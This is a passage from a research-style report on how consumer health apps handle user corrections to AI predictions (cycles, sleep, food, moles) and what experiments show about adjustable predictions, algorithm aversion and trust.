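A woman who switches from Clue to Google Health after a year of logging could therefore find that changing a number that affected her predictions in Clue has no effect on them in Google Health.

Users can also enter a correction in the wrong place. In Google Health, recording how heavy the bleeding is doesn't log a period, so someone who only taps "heavy" hasn't recorded that her period has started. In an older Fitbit forum complaint, *Predicted period should move when I say "not yet"*, Mirumel described a correction that seemed to have no effect. She had answered "not yet" when the app asked about her period, but it still counted her as being in the predicted period.

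Sleep trackers accept more direct corrections, within limits. Oura lets wearers shorten a night's recorded sleep, but not extend it, for up to three days afterwards. Its stated reason is that the body is typically a better judge of sleep than the mind. Yet Oura also says the ring can mistake lying still for sleep, and movement or a raised heart rate for wakefulness. Wearers can correct only the first error, which is probably the more common one, since wearables tend to mistake wakefulness for sleep.

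Google lets users edit or delete a night's sleep but doesn't explain in its instructions whether the sleep score changes. It warns that extending a night may leave gaps in the chart of sleep stages. In November 2025, a "product expert" on the company's forum told Fitbit user CJW88 (2025) that the app should recalculate both the stages and the score after an edit. A month later, Bfm129 (2025) reported that the app saved the new times but no longer updated the score. This single complaint could reflect a temporary bug, but it shows why users need to see what an edit has changed as well as whether the app has saved it.

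In the table, "undocumented" means that the company's help pages don't answer the question, though its privacy policy might. "Not checked" means that the comparison doesn't cover that question.

| App and prediction | What users can change | Does the app recalculate? | Do corrections train the shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue, periods | Period dates, cycle length, whether a past cycle counts | Yes, for upcoming cycles | Undocumented |
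| Flo, periods | Period dates, symptoms, ovulation tests | Yes | Health data may improve the algorithms, but Flo doesn't single out corrections |
| Google Health, periods | Period dates, ovulation tests | Yes, for future predictions | Undocumented |
| Samsung Health, periods | Cycle data | Yes, for future predictions | Not checked |
| Oura, sleep | Bedtime and wake-up time, but only to shorten the night | Yes, for that day | Undocumented |
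| Google Health, sleep | Start and end times, or the whole entry | Undocumented, and forum posts conflict | Undocumented |
| WHOOP, sleep | Start and end times | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google Health, activity | Steps, floors and active minutes, by deleting them | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google Health, meals from photos | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Other food-photo apps | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
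| Symptom checkers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| ChatGPT's health feature | Entries in the health profile, such as a medicine | Not checked | Not the foundation models, if the conversation uses connected data |

Samsung says only that its app will take new cycle data into account in future predictions. This describes the user's own forecasts but doesn't provide the information needed to fill in the last column.

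Flo comes closest to saying whether it trains its models on corrections. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2026), which applies to residents of Washington and Nevada, says the company may use health data to develop and improve its algorithms for services such as cycle predictions. Corrected period dates are health data, so presumably they could be used this way. But the notice doesn't say whether Flo treats a corrected date differently from any other, or whether it uses its prediction errors to improve its algorithms. Flo also promises never to use personal data to train third-party AI models, but this doesn't rule out using the data to train its own.

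When an app doesn't explain what a correction does, users guess. On WHOOP's forum, SeekAdventure22, in *Add a sleep now button to WHOOP software*, described editing sleep times by hand to "train" the device to recognize them, without knowing whether this was possible. WHOOP could have explained in a sentence beside the edit button whether edits affect later detection, so that users would know whether to keep making them for that purpose.

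### Why a company may not learn from every correction

Users make mistakes too. In *Correction of a manual entry for sleep*, a WHOOP user, drhl, entered the wrong hours after the device failed to record a night, and what was apparently the recovery score dropped to about 3%. The fix was to edit the hours again. If the entry had also gone into a training set, its effect would have been much harder to undo.

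Even people who are usually right can be wrong in most of their corrections. Suppose a tracker is right 90% of the time about whether its wearer is awake, her memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the tracker right in 18% and the wearer right in 8%, so about 69% of her corrections will be wrong. An app that accepted them all would fall from 90% to 80% accuracy.

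Users' corrections are likely to be more reliable for food than for sleep. If an app recognizes 90% of dishes and the user is right about 99% of what is on her plate, about 92% of her corrections will be right. A company therefore has good reason to accept a new food label and to be more careful with a claim about being awake at 3 a.m. But the same user may know that she was reading until midnight, so the company shouldn't dismiss everything she says about her sleep.

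An older email experiment shows that learning from users can have very different results. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues had students sort email that wasn't their own into folders and tell a program which words mattered. The 30 students included in the analysis chose the same folder as the original owner only 64.2% of the time, though they would probably have done better with their own email. For 60% of participants, the program became more accurate than a version that learned only from the owner's folders. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 46% drop to a 54% gain.

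People who send corrections may also differ from those who don't. According to *Examining Menstrual Tracking to Inform the Design of Personal Informatics Tools*, women abandon inaccurate trackers and look for better ones. The women who get the least accurate predictions may therefore leave before correcting many of them, and a model that learns from those who stay could improve mainly for people whose predictions are already accurate.

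Feedback can also give a misleading picture of accuracy because users respond to some predictions more than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions are right. If users report 10% of the wrong ones and confirm 1% of the right ones, the company receives 10 complaints and 9 confirmations. If it calculated accuracy from these responses alone, it would get 47% instead of 90%. The bias can also go the other way. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments in which people who trained simulated agents, such as a cooking robot, gave more positive than negative feedback. Most users of another system, which separated objects from the background of a picture, concentrated on the parts it had got wrong. None of these tasks involved health, but the results suggest that a company should find out how its own users give feedback before it draws conclusions from the totals.

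Some edits express a wish or a preference. For example, the woman who altered her past period dates did so to get better mood predictions. Someone might also extend a night's sleep to improve their score, but Oura's rule prevents this. Clue says that people may set a cycle length to match their health goals or a clinician's advice, so the number they enter isn't necessarily an observation about their bodies. Clue also suggests hiding a cycle after events such as a miscarriage or emergency contraception. The user hides that cycle because it is a poor guide to the next one, but it did happen, so a model that treated it as a logging error would learn something false.

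Keeping the shared model fixed can also be safer. If corrections changed it every day, the accuracy figures from its last test would be for an older version. A batch of bad corrections could also make it worse for a small group without anyone noticing. A company can avoid these problems by collecting corrections, retraining a separate copy of the model and testing that copy on cases with known answers before release. As with calibration, it should test separately for groups such as people with irregular cycles.

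The app should still apply a correction to the user's own account. If she says her period began on Tuesday, the app can use that date in her forecasts right away and decide later whether to use it in anyone else's.

### What a "thumbs down" leaves out

A company that receives a "thumbs down" learns that somebody was dissatisfied, but usually not why. For example, 0 out of 4 readers found Clue's help page on atypical cycles helpful, according to the count beneath its instructions. The steps may not have worked, they may have worked without improving the predictions, or the readers may have been looking for something else.

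The same button is even less informative below a long answer from a health chatbot. The user may object to one sentence or to the tone of the whole reply, or may dislike an answer that is correct. Timing is also a problem with a heart-rhythm alert, because someone who dismisses it immediately can't yet know what an ECG will show.

The reason for a rejection can matter more than the rejection itself. Google's health coach lets users change a workout by chat, and its examples include a busy treadmill and an injured foot. Both are reasons to reject today's run, and a thumbs down would record them identically. But the treadmill will probably be free tomorrow, while the foot may rule out running for weeks.

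Stumpf and colleagues similarly criticize systems that only let users mark a prediction as wrong or give the correct one. Amershi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Stumpf's team let people comment freely on a program's explanations. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, including suggestions that the program consider different information or give some information more weight.

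Sometimes the user objects to the available categories. One researcher in Zhou and colleagues' self-tracking study found it strange that her app listed anxiety separately from moods, because she considered it a mood. A user can't express that objection by marking a prediction as inaccurate or choosing another option from the same list.

Users may also know a relevant fact without knowing the right answer. In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues asked people what else an AI should consider when it predicts their salary. Of the 41 participants whose answers they kept, 25 preferred that an employer use the AI with their extra information, and three objected. The AI was hypothetical, so the study can't show that the information would have improved its predictions. In a health app, a user who doesn't know how much deep sleep she got might still be able to report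 a missing fact, such as a fever, a night shift or a new medicine.

Providing such facts takes effort, though. In a second study by the same team, 58 people answered 22 questions about their health and found it demanding. They were confident that they could pick the most useful questions, but most still preferred to let a computer choose. Amershi and colleagues also report that people who taught a robot became annoyed by its constant questions. After a thumbs down, an app could therefore ask only "What was wrong?" and "How do you know?" The second answer would let the company tell whether a correction was based on a biopsy result or a hunch.

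The app should then show the user what her answer changed. The email program in Stumpf and colleagues' experiment highlighted in red every message whose predicted folder changed after the user's feedback, and it had an undo button. A period tracker could show the change in one line, such as "Next period: 30 June (was 4 July)."

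## Does being able to adjust a prediction lead people to use it well?

People are more willing to use a prediction if they can change it, even when their changes don't update the model. In the experiments that found this, the model usually predicted better than the participants did, so using it more made their forecasts more accurate. Their changes to its predictions mostly didn't improve accuracy. None of these experiments involved a consumer health app, and in health a user's own judgment is sometimes more accurate than the model's prediction.

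### Experiments on algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that predicts better than people do, typically after seeing it make mistakes. But according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only if the algorithm is recognizably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Someone who ignores a skin app with no published accuracy figures is averse only in the broader sense, and may be right to ignore it.

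In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control over an imperfect model makes people more willing to use it. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned them a bonus of up to $5.

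Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all 20 students or make their own forecasts without seeing the model's. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. Another group didn't have to choose, and could see every forecast and use it as much as they liked.

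Every group that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, because more people in those groups used the model. The people who couldn't adjust the forecasts were no worse at forecasting.

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use them. In a second study with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even if every 2-percentile change went in the right direction, the average error would still be at least 15.5. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecasts than about making them more accurate.

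Being able to adjust a forecast also makes people more likely to choose it when it comes from a person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the forecasts of an earlier participant who wasn't an expert. Letting people adjust these forecasts raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%, about as large a rise as for the algorithm.

### Later replications

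Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task and registered their plan in advance. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bikes, and the model was off by about 80. Of the participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 51.1% used it when they couldn't change its predictions, and 73.9% used it when they could change them by up to 50 bikes.

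Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. But the study was fairly small. A rough 95% range for the difference is −11 to +18 percentage points, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs didn't explain individual predictions.

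Showing people how a model works can even make them less willing to follow its recommendations. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, where employees decided how much stock to send to each store. They were more averse to recommendations from a model they could interpret than to those from one they couldn't.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared control over a model's outputs with control over how it is built in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. They only partly confirmed that letting people adjust outputs reduces aversion, and they reported problems reproducing the effect on two online platforms. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change which inputs the model used did not. Giving people both kinds of control worked no better than giving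 them one. If this holds for health apps, a settings page where users pick the data behind a prediction may not make them more willing to use the prediction.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect among 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university. They used the test-score task again, but participants chose between a model's forecasts and equally accurate forecasts from another person. Participants chose the model two-thirds of the time even when they couldn't adjust the forecasts, so there was little aversion to the model to overcome.

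The table also includes an experiment from an earlier manuscript by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which 1,040 online workers ranked U.S. states by number of airline passengers.

| Experiment | What people predicted | Chose the model when it was fixed | Chose it when it was adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Test scores | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Test scores | 47% | 68–71% |
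| Dietvorst and colleagues, earlier manuscript | Airline passengers | 47% | 75–77% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Bike rentals | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova (the alternative was another person's forecast) | Test scores | 66% | 73% |

### Do people change the right predictions?

Measuring the effect of people's adjustments requires comparing people who all use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues made this comparison in the first round of a third study, with 818 online workers. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. Those who had to accept the forecasts made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely, though the latter group earned only about a cent less in bonuses. The group with the 10-percentile limit fell in between.

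Sele and Chugunova got a similar result. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants had to submit the forecast as it was and 18.0 when they could change it. Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, so they weren't simply accepting them.

Worse, participants changed bad forecasts less often than the others. Sele and Chugunova separated out the least accurate quarter of forecasts, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did change a forecast, they moved the bad ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. This makes sense because participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so a student who did much better than those facts suggested would have surprised them.

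Wrong advice can also influence people's judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely gave forecasts that differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average. The difference was 18.7 percentiles for people who had to choose in advance whether to use the fixed model, and who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. This influence helps when the model is the better forecaster, but it makes a bad prediction harder to correct.

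Participants who could change the model's predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Bohlen and colleagues are more optimistic about people's changes. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, which suggests to them that people can find and correct its shortcomings. But 165 participants could see and change the predictions, so at least 98 of them did no better than the model. Someone who nudged each prediction slightly up or down at random would also beat the model over 20 predictions almost half the time.

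One possible reason is "naïve advice weighting", a hypothesis from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026) that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They then adjust the algorithm's prediction too much when they have no extra information and too little when they do.

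People may also change a forecast just to make it their own. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research that attributes some of the damage from human adjustments to optimism and to small changes of this kind. The same research team studied experts in supply-chain companies. According to Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier manuscript, the experts' large adjustments tended to reduce errors, while their small ones were unnecessary.

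The closest evidence from health concerns radiologists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two. If a doctor and a model both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

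App users could easily make the same mistake. Someone who worries about a mole because it is dark may take a skin app's warning as confirmation, even though the warning may be based on the same dark colour. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the effect of AI advice depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has.

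### When greater use outweighs worse predictions

Adjustability can therefore improve accuracy by getting more people to use a good model, and reduce it by letting them make the model's predictions worse. It lowers the average error if:

*p*₁ × (*H* − *A*) > *p*₀ × (*H* − *M*)

Here *H* is the average error of people who don't use the model, *M* is the model's own error, and *A* is the error of its predictions after people have adjusted them. The share of people who use the model is *p*₀ when they can't adjust its predictions and *p*₁ when they can.

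The errors in the table come from the second round of the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants chose how to forecast. Those who forecast without the model were off by 24.5 percentiles, those who used the model unchanged by 18.2, those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9, and those who adjusted it freely by 20.3. The table combines these errors with the rates of use from the second study, which were 47% for the fixed model and 71% for the adjustable one. The combined figures depend on the assumption that free adjustment would attract as many people as limited adjustment.

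| | Average error if people can decline the model | Average error if everyone uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictions | 21.5 | 18.2 |
| Adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Freely adjustable | 21.5 | 20.3 |

When people can adjust predictions freely, their changes reduce accuracy enough to cancel almost all the benefit of greater use. Limiting the adjustments preserves the whole benefit, because the adjusted predictions were at least as accurate as the unchanged ones. These estimates are rough, because participants chose their own method in that round and those who relied on themselves may have been worse forecasters to begin with.

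The right-hand column is probably the better guide to many health apps. Someone who buys a sleep tracker chooses once to use its model, and the prediction is then on the screen every morning. Being able to adjust the prediction might still keep her from giving up on the tracker, but the experiments can't show this because they lasted a single session.

### Adjusting a model can make it seem better

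In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could change the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves, although everyone had the same model. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who couldn't change its forecasts in the first. Part of this gap may be because the second group hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how hard the task was.

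Dietvorst and colleagues also reported in their earlier manuscript that people who could adjust the forecasts were less disappointed when they learned how large their errors had been. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who couldn't make adjustments, even though their forecasts were slightly more accurate. The later version omits this comparison because participants had learned about other forecasting methods just before giving the second set of ratings, which could have affected their answers.

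If the effect is real, it helps people who use an accurate model but could harm those who use an inaccurate one. A woman whose period tracker is often wrong by a week has good reason to stop relying on it, but if she can move the predicted date by a day or two, she may feel partly responsible for the misses and keep using the app. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants who could make changes produced less accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, yet they were more confident in them, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

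### A health app where adjustment works

Letting users adjust health predictions improves them only if the model is more accurate than the user on most predictions and the user knows which ones to change. An app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photo could meet both conditions.

Suppose a man photographs 100 home-cooked meals. For 80 of them, the app is off by 60 calories on average. The other 20 each contain two tablespoons of oil that doesn't show in the photo, and the app's estimates for these are 300 calories too low. The app's average error across all 100 meals is 108 calories, so if his own guesses would be off by 200 on average, he should use the app.

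He also knows which meals contain the oil, because he cooked them. If he adds 240 calories to each of those 20 estimates and leaves the rest alone, the average error falls from 108 calories to 60. If he spreads the same total correction over all the meals, which is an example of naïve advice weighting, he adds 48 calories to each and the average error falls to 98 at best.

A tight limit would work poorly in this app. If he could change each estimate by only 50 calories, the average error would again be 98, even if he picked exactly the right meals. Limits worked in the test-score experiments because participants knew nothing that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Health app users often have such information, and it can justify large changes.

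A better design would ask the user for the missing fact and let the app recalculate. A button marked "I added oil" would prevent arbitrary adjustments without limiting the size of a justified one. But Cheng and Chouldechova found that control over a model's inputs didn't reduce aversion to the algorithm, so users might like this design less than a slider. However, their participants changed which inputs were used to train a model, which is quite different from telling an app about a particular meal.

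### Two health apps where it doesn't

Suppose that 1,000 people each check a mole with a skin app, and 20 of the moles are cancerous. The app flags 18 of the cancers and 196 of the 980 harmless moles. Users can change "see a doctor" to "probably harmless", either through a setting, if the app has one, or in effect by dismissing the warning.

Most users can't tell which warnings are false. If they dismiss a third of the warnings regardless of whether the mole is cancerous, the results change as follows:

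| | App alone | After users' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 196 | 131 |
| Correct ratings | 80.2% | 86.1% |

The share of correct ratings rises because most of the warnings were false, but four times as many people would wrongly believe their cancer was harmless. The company could still truthfully report that its users' changes had made the app more accurate, and the users would probably be happier with it.

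Greater use of a skin app could also do harm, even if nobody changed a rating. Participants who turned down the model in the forecasting experiments had to rely on their own guesses, but someone who turns down a skin app may go to a dermatologist, who is likely to be more accurate. If being able to adjust the app's ratings persuades that person to use it instead, their chance of having a cancer detected may fall.

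Users know some things about their moles that a single photo can't show, for example that one has grown or started to bleed. Because these changes are reasons to be more worried, the app could let users raise the urgency of its advice but not lower it. This would lead to some unnecessary appointments, but users couldn't turn a correct warning into false reassurance.

Mood predictions don't meet the other condition, that the model be better than the user, because only she can say how she feels. If she ignores a prediction that she is irritable, that isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Limiting how far she can change the prediction would also make no sense. An app that let her change "irritable" to "slightly irritable" but not to "cheerful" would only keep her answer close to its guess.

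Still, letting people freely adjust mood predictions has a clear advantage, regardless of how often they use the model. The woman who altered her past period dates to get better mood predictions could have adjusted the predictions directly and kept her period record accurate.

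## Does correcting a model's errors raise or lower trust in it?

Correcting a model's errors lowered people's trust in it in one experiment, raised it in another and made no clear difference in most of the rest. Most participants who made corrections believed the model was learning from them or soon would, whereas the forecasters discussed above changed predictions without teaching the model anything. The tasks were mostly unrelated to health, such as finding faces in photos. A few studies have looked at corrections in health settings, but none measured separately how often people relied on right and wrong predictions.

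### Less trust, even in a model that improved

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 online workers in the United States to review 90 photos in three rounds of 30. The researchers had made boxes marking the human faces in the photos, but presented them as a model's output. They put errors in 18 of the photos, where some boxes surrounded things that weren't faces and some faces had no box.

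About half the participants corrected these errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the model would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other participants only marked each photo as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

All participants saw 18 errors, but the errors were spread differently across the rounds. The model's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. The corrections did not affect the model's accuracy.

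People who corrected the boxes trusted the model less than people who only marked the photos, and they gave lower estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the model then improved, but the loss of trust did not differ significantly whether accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. Participants who saw accuracy rise rated the model as having improved far more than those who saw it fall, so the people who made corrections apparently trusted it less even when they noticed it improving.

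Correcting the boxes had a small effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Lower trust may also have been reasonable. One of the three statements used to measure trust was that the model's outputs were as good as those of a highly competent person, who would rarely get the faces wrong in as many as one photo out of five.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of fixing errors from the effect of believing that the model learns, because the same people fixed errors and held that belief.

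### Three later experiments

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published an experiment that does separate them. Their 107 participants did the face task again, with the accuracy fixed at 80% in every round. Some fixed the boxes and others only marked the photos. In each group, the researchers told only some people that the model would learn from their answers.

The researchers report in the abstract that correcting errors of this kind lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but their results for the experiment don't support this. Fixing the boxes had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. It affected only how people thought the model had changed over the three rounds, and those who fixed boxes took a more negative view. Telling people the model was learning made no significant difference to any of these measures.

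The one significant result, for perceived change, had a test statistic of 3.95, barely above the significance cut-off of about 3.93. The statistic for estimated accuracy was 3.71. These values are too close together to support the conclusion that correcting errors affects perceived change but not estimated accuracy.

The experiment also doesn't refute the earlier finding. If fixing errors lowers trust by as much as it seemed to in 2020, a study of 107 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting the effect. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this isn't a fully independent test. The researchers collected new data only for people who fixed boxes without expecting the model to learn, and for people who marked photos and did expect it to. The people who had heard that the model was learning may not have been convinced. When asked whether it used their feedback correctly,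 their average answer was 4.7 out of 7.

The other two experiments used text instead of photos. A model guessed whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and displayed the five words that most influenced its guess. One group of participants gave the model no feedback. A second group corrected its wrong guesses and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group did all this and also changed the list of words. The researchers told both feedback groups that the model would update between rounds, but it was right 80% of the time throughout.

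Feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy, either among 144 online workers or among 94 computing students. But in both experiments, participants' estimates of the model's accuracy rose over the three rounds, even in the group that gave no feedback and had no reason to think the model was learning. In the face experiment, by contrast, estimates fell between the first round and the third.

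The order of the passages may explain part of the rise. The online workers all saw the passages in the same order, and the round accounted for about 17% of the variation in their estimates. The researchers varied the order for the students, and the round accounted for only 4.5%, though the students may also have differed from the online workers in other ways. The rise didn't disappear even when the order varied, so order can't be the whole explanation.

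### Why both drifts are failures of appropriate trust

The model was right 80% of the time in every round of all three experiments, so estimates of its accuracy that steadily rose or fell must have been wrong in at least some rounds.

Suppose a woman uses a food app that labels 80% of her meals correctly. She checks each label while she believes the app's accuracy is between 75% and 85%, but she would stop checking if she thought it was higher and delete the app if she thought it was lower. Now suppose her estimate changes while the app's actual accuracy stays the same. If her estimate rises to 90%, about 20 wrong labels in every 100 will enter her food diary unnoticed, which is overreliance. If it falls to 70%, she will lose 80 correct labels in every 100, which is underreliance.

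To correct a health app, a user has to know which of its labels are wrong. The experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues couldn't test this, because participants could see for themselves whether a box contained a face and never had to rely on the model. The researchers also excluded anyone who was less than 75% accurate at recognizing either the model's errors or its correct outputs. The results are therefore a better guide to food labels, which users can often check themselves, than to sleep stages or heart-rhythm alerts, which they usually can't.

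### More trust in a weak model that is about to learn

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found that giving feedback can raise trust. Participants imagined that they had to sort a boss's emails into those about hockey and those about baseball, and reviewed a model's labels for 20 of them. The model was about 75% accurate in the first experiment, which had 178 participants, and about 95% accurate in the second, which had 180.

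Some participants gave the model no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its label for each email, and some suggested three words per email that should influence its label. Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the model.

With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, apparently because they showed how poor the model's reasoning was. People who suggested words trusted the model more than those who gave no feedback did, even though they rated it as less accurate.

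Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback after the twentieth email, then asked whether they would trust it to sort the boss's emails. Participants were therefore partly judging a better model that they hadn't seen yet. Their optimism was justified, because when the researchers later added each person's feedback to the model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words.

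The stronger model had much less room to improve. Its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.1% with corrected labels and to 95.8% with suggested words. Feedback had no overall effect on trust, but people who suggested words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who did neither. They may have disliked doing detailed work for a model that seemed to need little correction, without being told how it used words.

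Timing could explain why the 2020 face experiment had a different result. People who fixed boxes saw two more rounds of errors after the model had supposedly begun to learn, while people who sorted emails rated the model before they saw any result of their feedback. A promise that a model will learn may raise trust until users find out how much it has learned. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

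Many people expect a model to improve even if nobody corrects it. Of the 60 participants who gave the weaker model no feedback, 47% expected it to do better on another set of emails. One wrote that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% recognized that the model had no feedback to learn from. If users of health apps think the same way, some will tolerate errors from a model that doesn't change because they expect it to improve.

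### Healthcare workers who retrained a model

The models in these experiments didn't actually learn while people were using them. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) studied one that did, a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Their 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers, some still in training, who had all cared for people with diabetes. They had ten minutes to improve the model and could retrain it as often as they liked.

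Half of the participants corrected the model by hand, choosing which facts about patients it should use, such as blood pressure or age, and setting upper and lower limits to exclude implausible values. The other half could only review and approve corrections that an algorithm proposed. Of the people who worked by hand, 84% ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% of those who used the automatic corrections.

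Trust hardly changed in either group, and it had no significant correlation with the accuracy of the model each person ended up with. Among the 37 people who worked by hand, the correlation was 0.21, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5. The study therefore can't rule out that people trusted better models somewhat more. But it suggests that companies shouldn't expect trust to rise just because users' corrections have worked.

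Participants had mixed feelings about their control. Many who worked by hand gained confidence by trying out changes, but some worried about damaging medical data, and some became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. App users who correct their own records have less to worry about, since a mistake usually affects only their own predictions, but they know less than a nurse about which values are implausible.

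### Corrections in food apps

Corrections are easier to study in food apps than in other health apps, because users generally know what they ate. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people corrected the same kinds of errors in two apps. In MyFitnessPal, they searched a database for the right food and edited the portion. In an app the researchers developed, they could describe the error in their own words or choose from suggested corrections, and the AI rewrote the record for them to check.

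Participants found the second method less demanding and made about half as many clicks with it. Their median trust rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for MyFitnessPal. But everyone used MyFitnessPal first, so practice could have helped the second method, and the two apps differed in more than how people corrected errors. The study also had no version without corrections, so it may suggest that an easy way to correct errors is better for trust than a laborious one, but it can't show whether letting people correct errors raises trust at all.

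The study by Liu and colleagues also can't show whether the extra trust was appropriate. The researchers chose the errors in advance and gave participants a card listing the correct foods and how they had been prepared. Participants had to judge the portion from the photo, but they didn't have to discover that the app had mistaken an omelette for mashed potatoes. At home, someone who trusts the app more may look less carefully for such mistakes. They also need to check the new record, because the AI may make unrequested changes when it rewrites the entry.

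In *SnappyMeal*, Bakar, Englhardt and colleagues (2025) tested a food app in daily life, though only six people completed the three weeks. They logged food 502 times, edited 104 of the logs and deleted 29. They liked being able to edit, rating it 4.3 out of 5. But the researchers didn't know what people had eaten, so the unchanged logs could have been right, or wrong without anyone noticing. The share of logs that users edit is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the app is or how much they rely on it.

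Correct information from a user can also make an estimate worse. SnappyMeal asks follow-up questions about meal photos, and Bakar and colleagues tested these questions separately on meals with known contents. When someone answered that the meat in one photo was beef, the calorie error fell from 240 to 112. When someone answered that another meal contained three strips of bacon, the error rose from 101 to 173, possibly because the app used a bad database entry for bacon. A user who answers correctly has good reason to expect a better estimate and can't see when the estimate has become worse.

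The same thing happened on a larger scale in a test of the Japanese app CALO mama. Sasaki, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrient and Food Group Prediction*, compared the app's estimates for 120 meals with records dietitians made while the food was being cooked. Research staff photographed the meals and then corrected the app's results by eye. The app's average was close to the true one for 11 of 30 nutrients before the corrections and 29 of 30 afterwards. The table shows three estimates that the corrections made worse and one that they improved.

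| Average per meal | True amount | App alone | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (kcal) | 562 | 505 | 571 |
| Total weight (g) | 524 | 521 | 572 |
| Vegetables (g) | 89 | 84 | 100 |
| Vitamin C (mg) | 34 | 36 | 39 |

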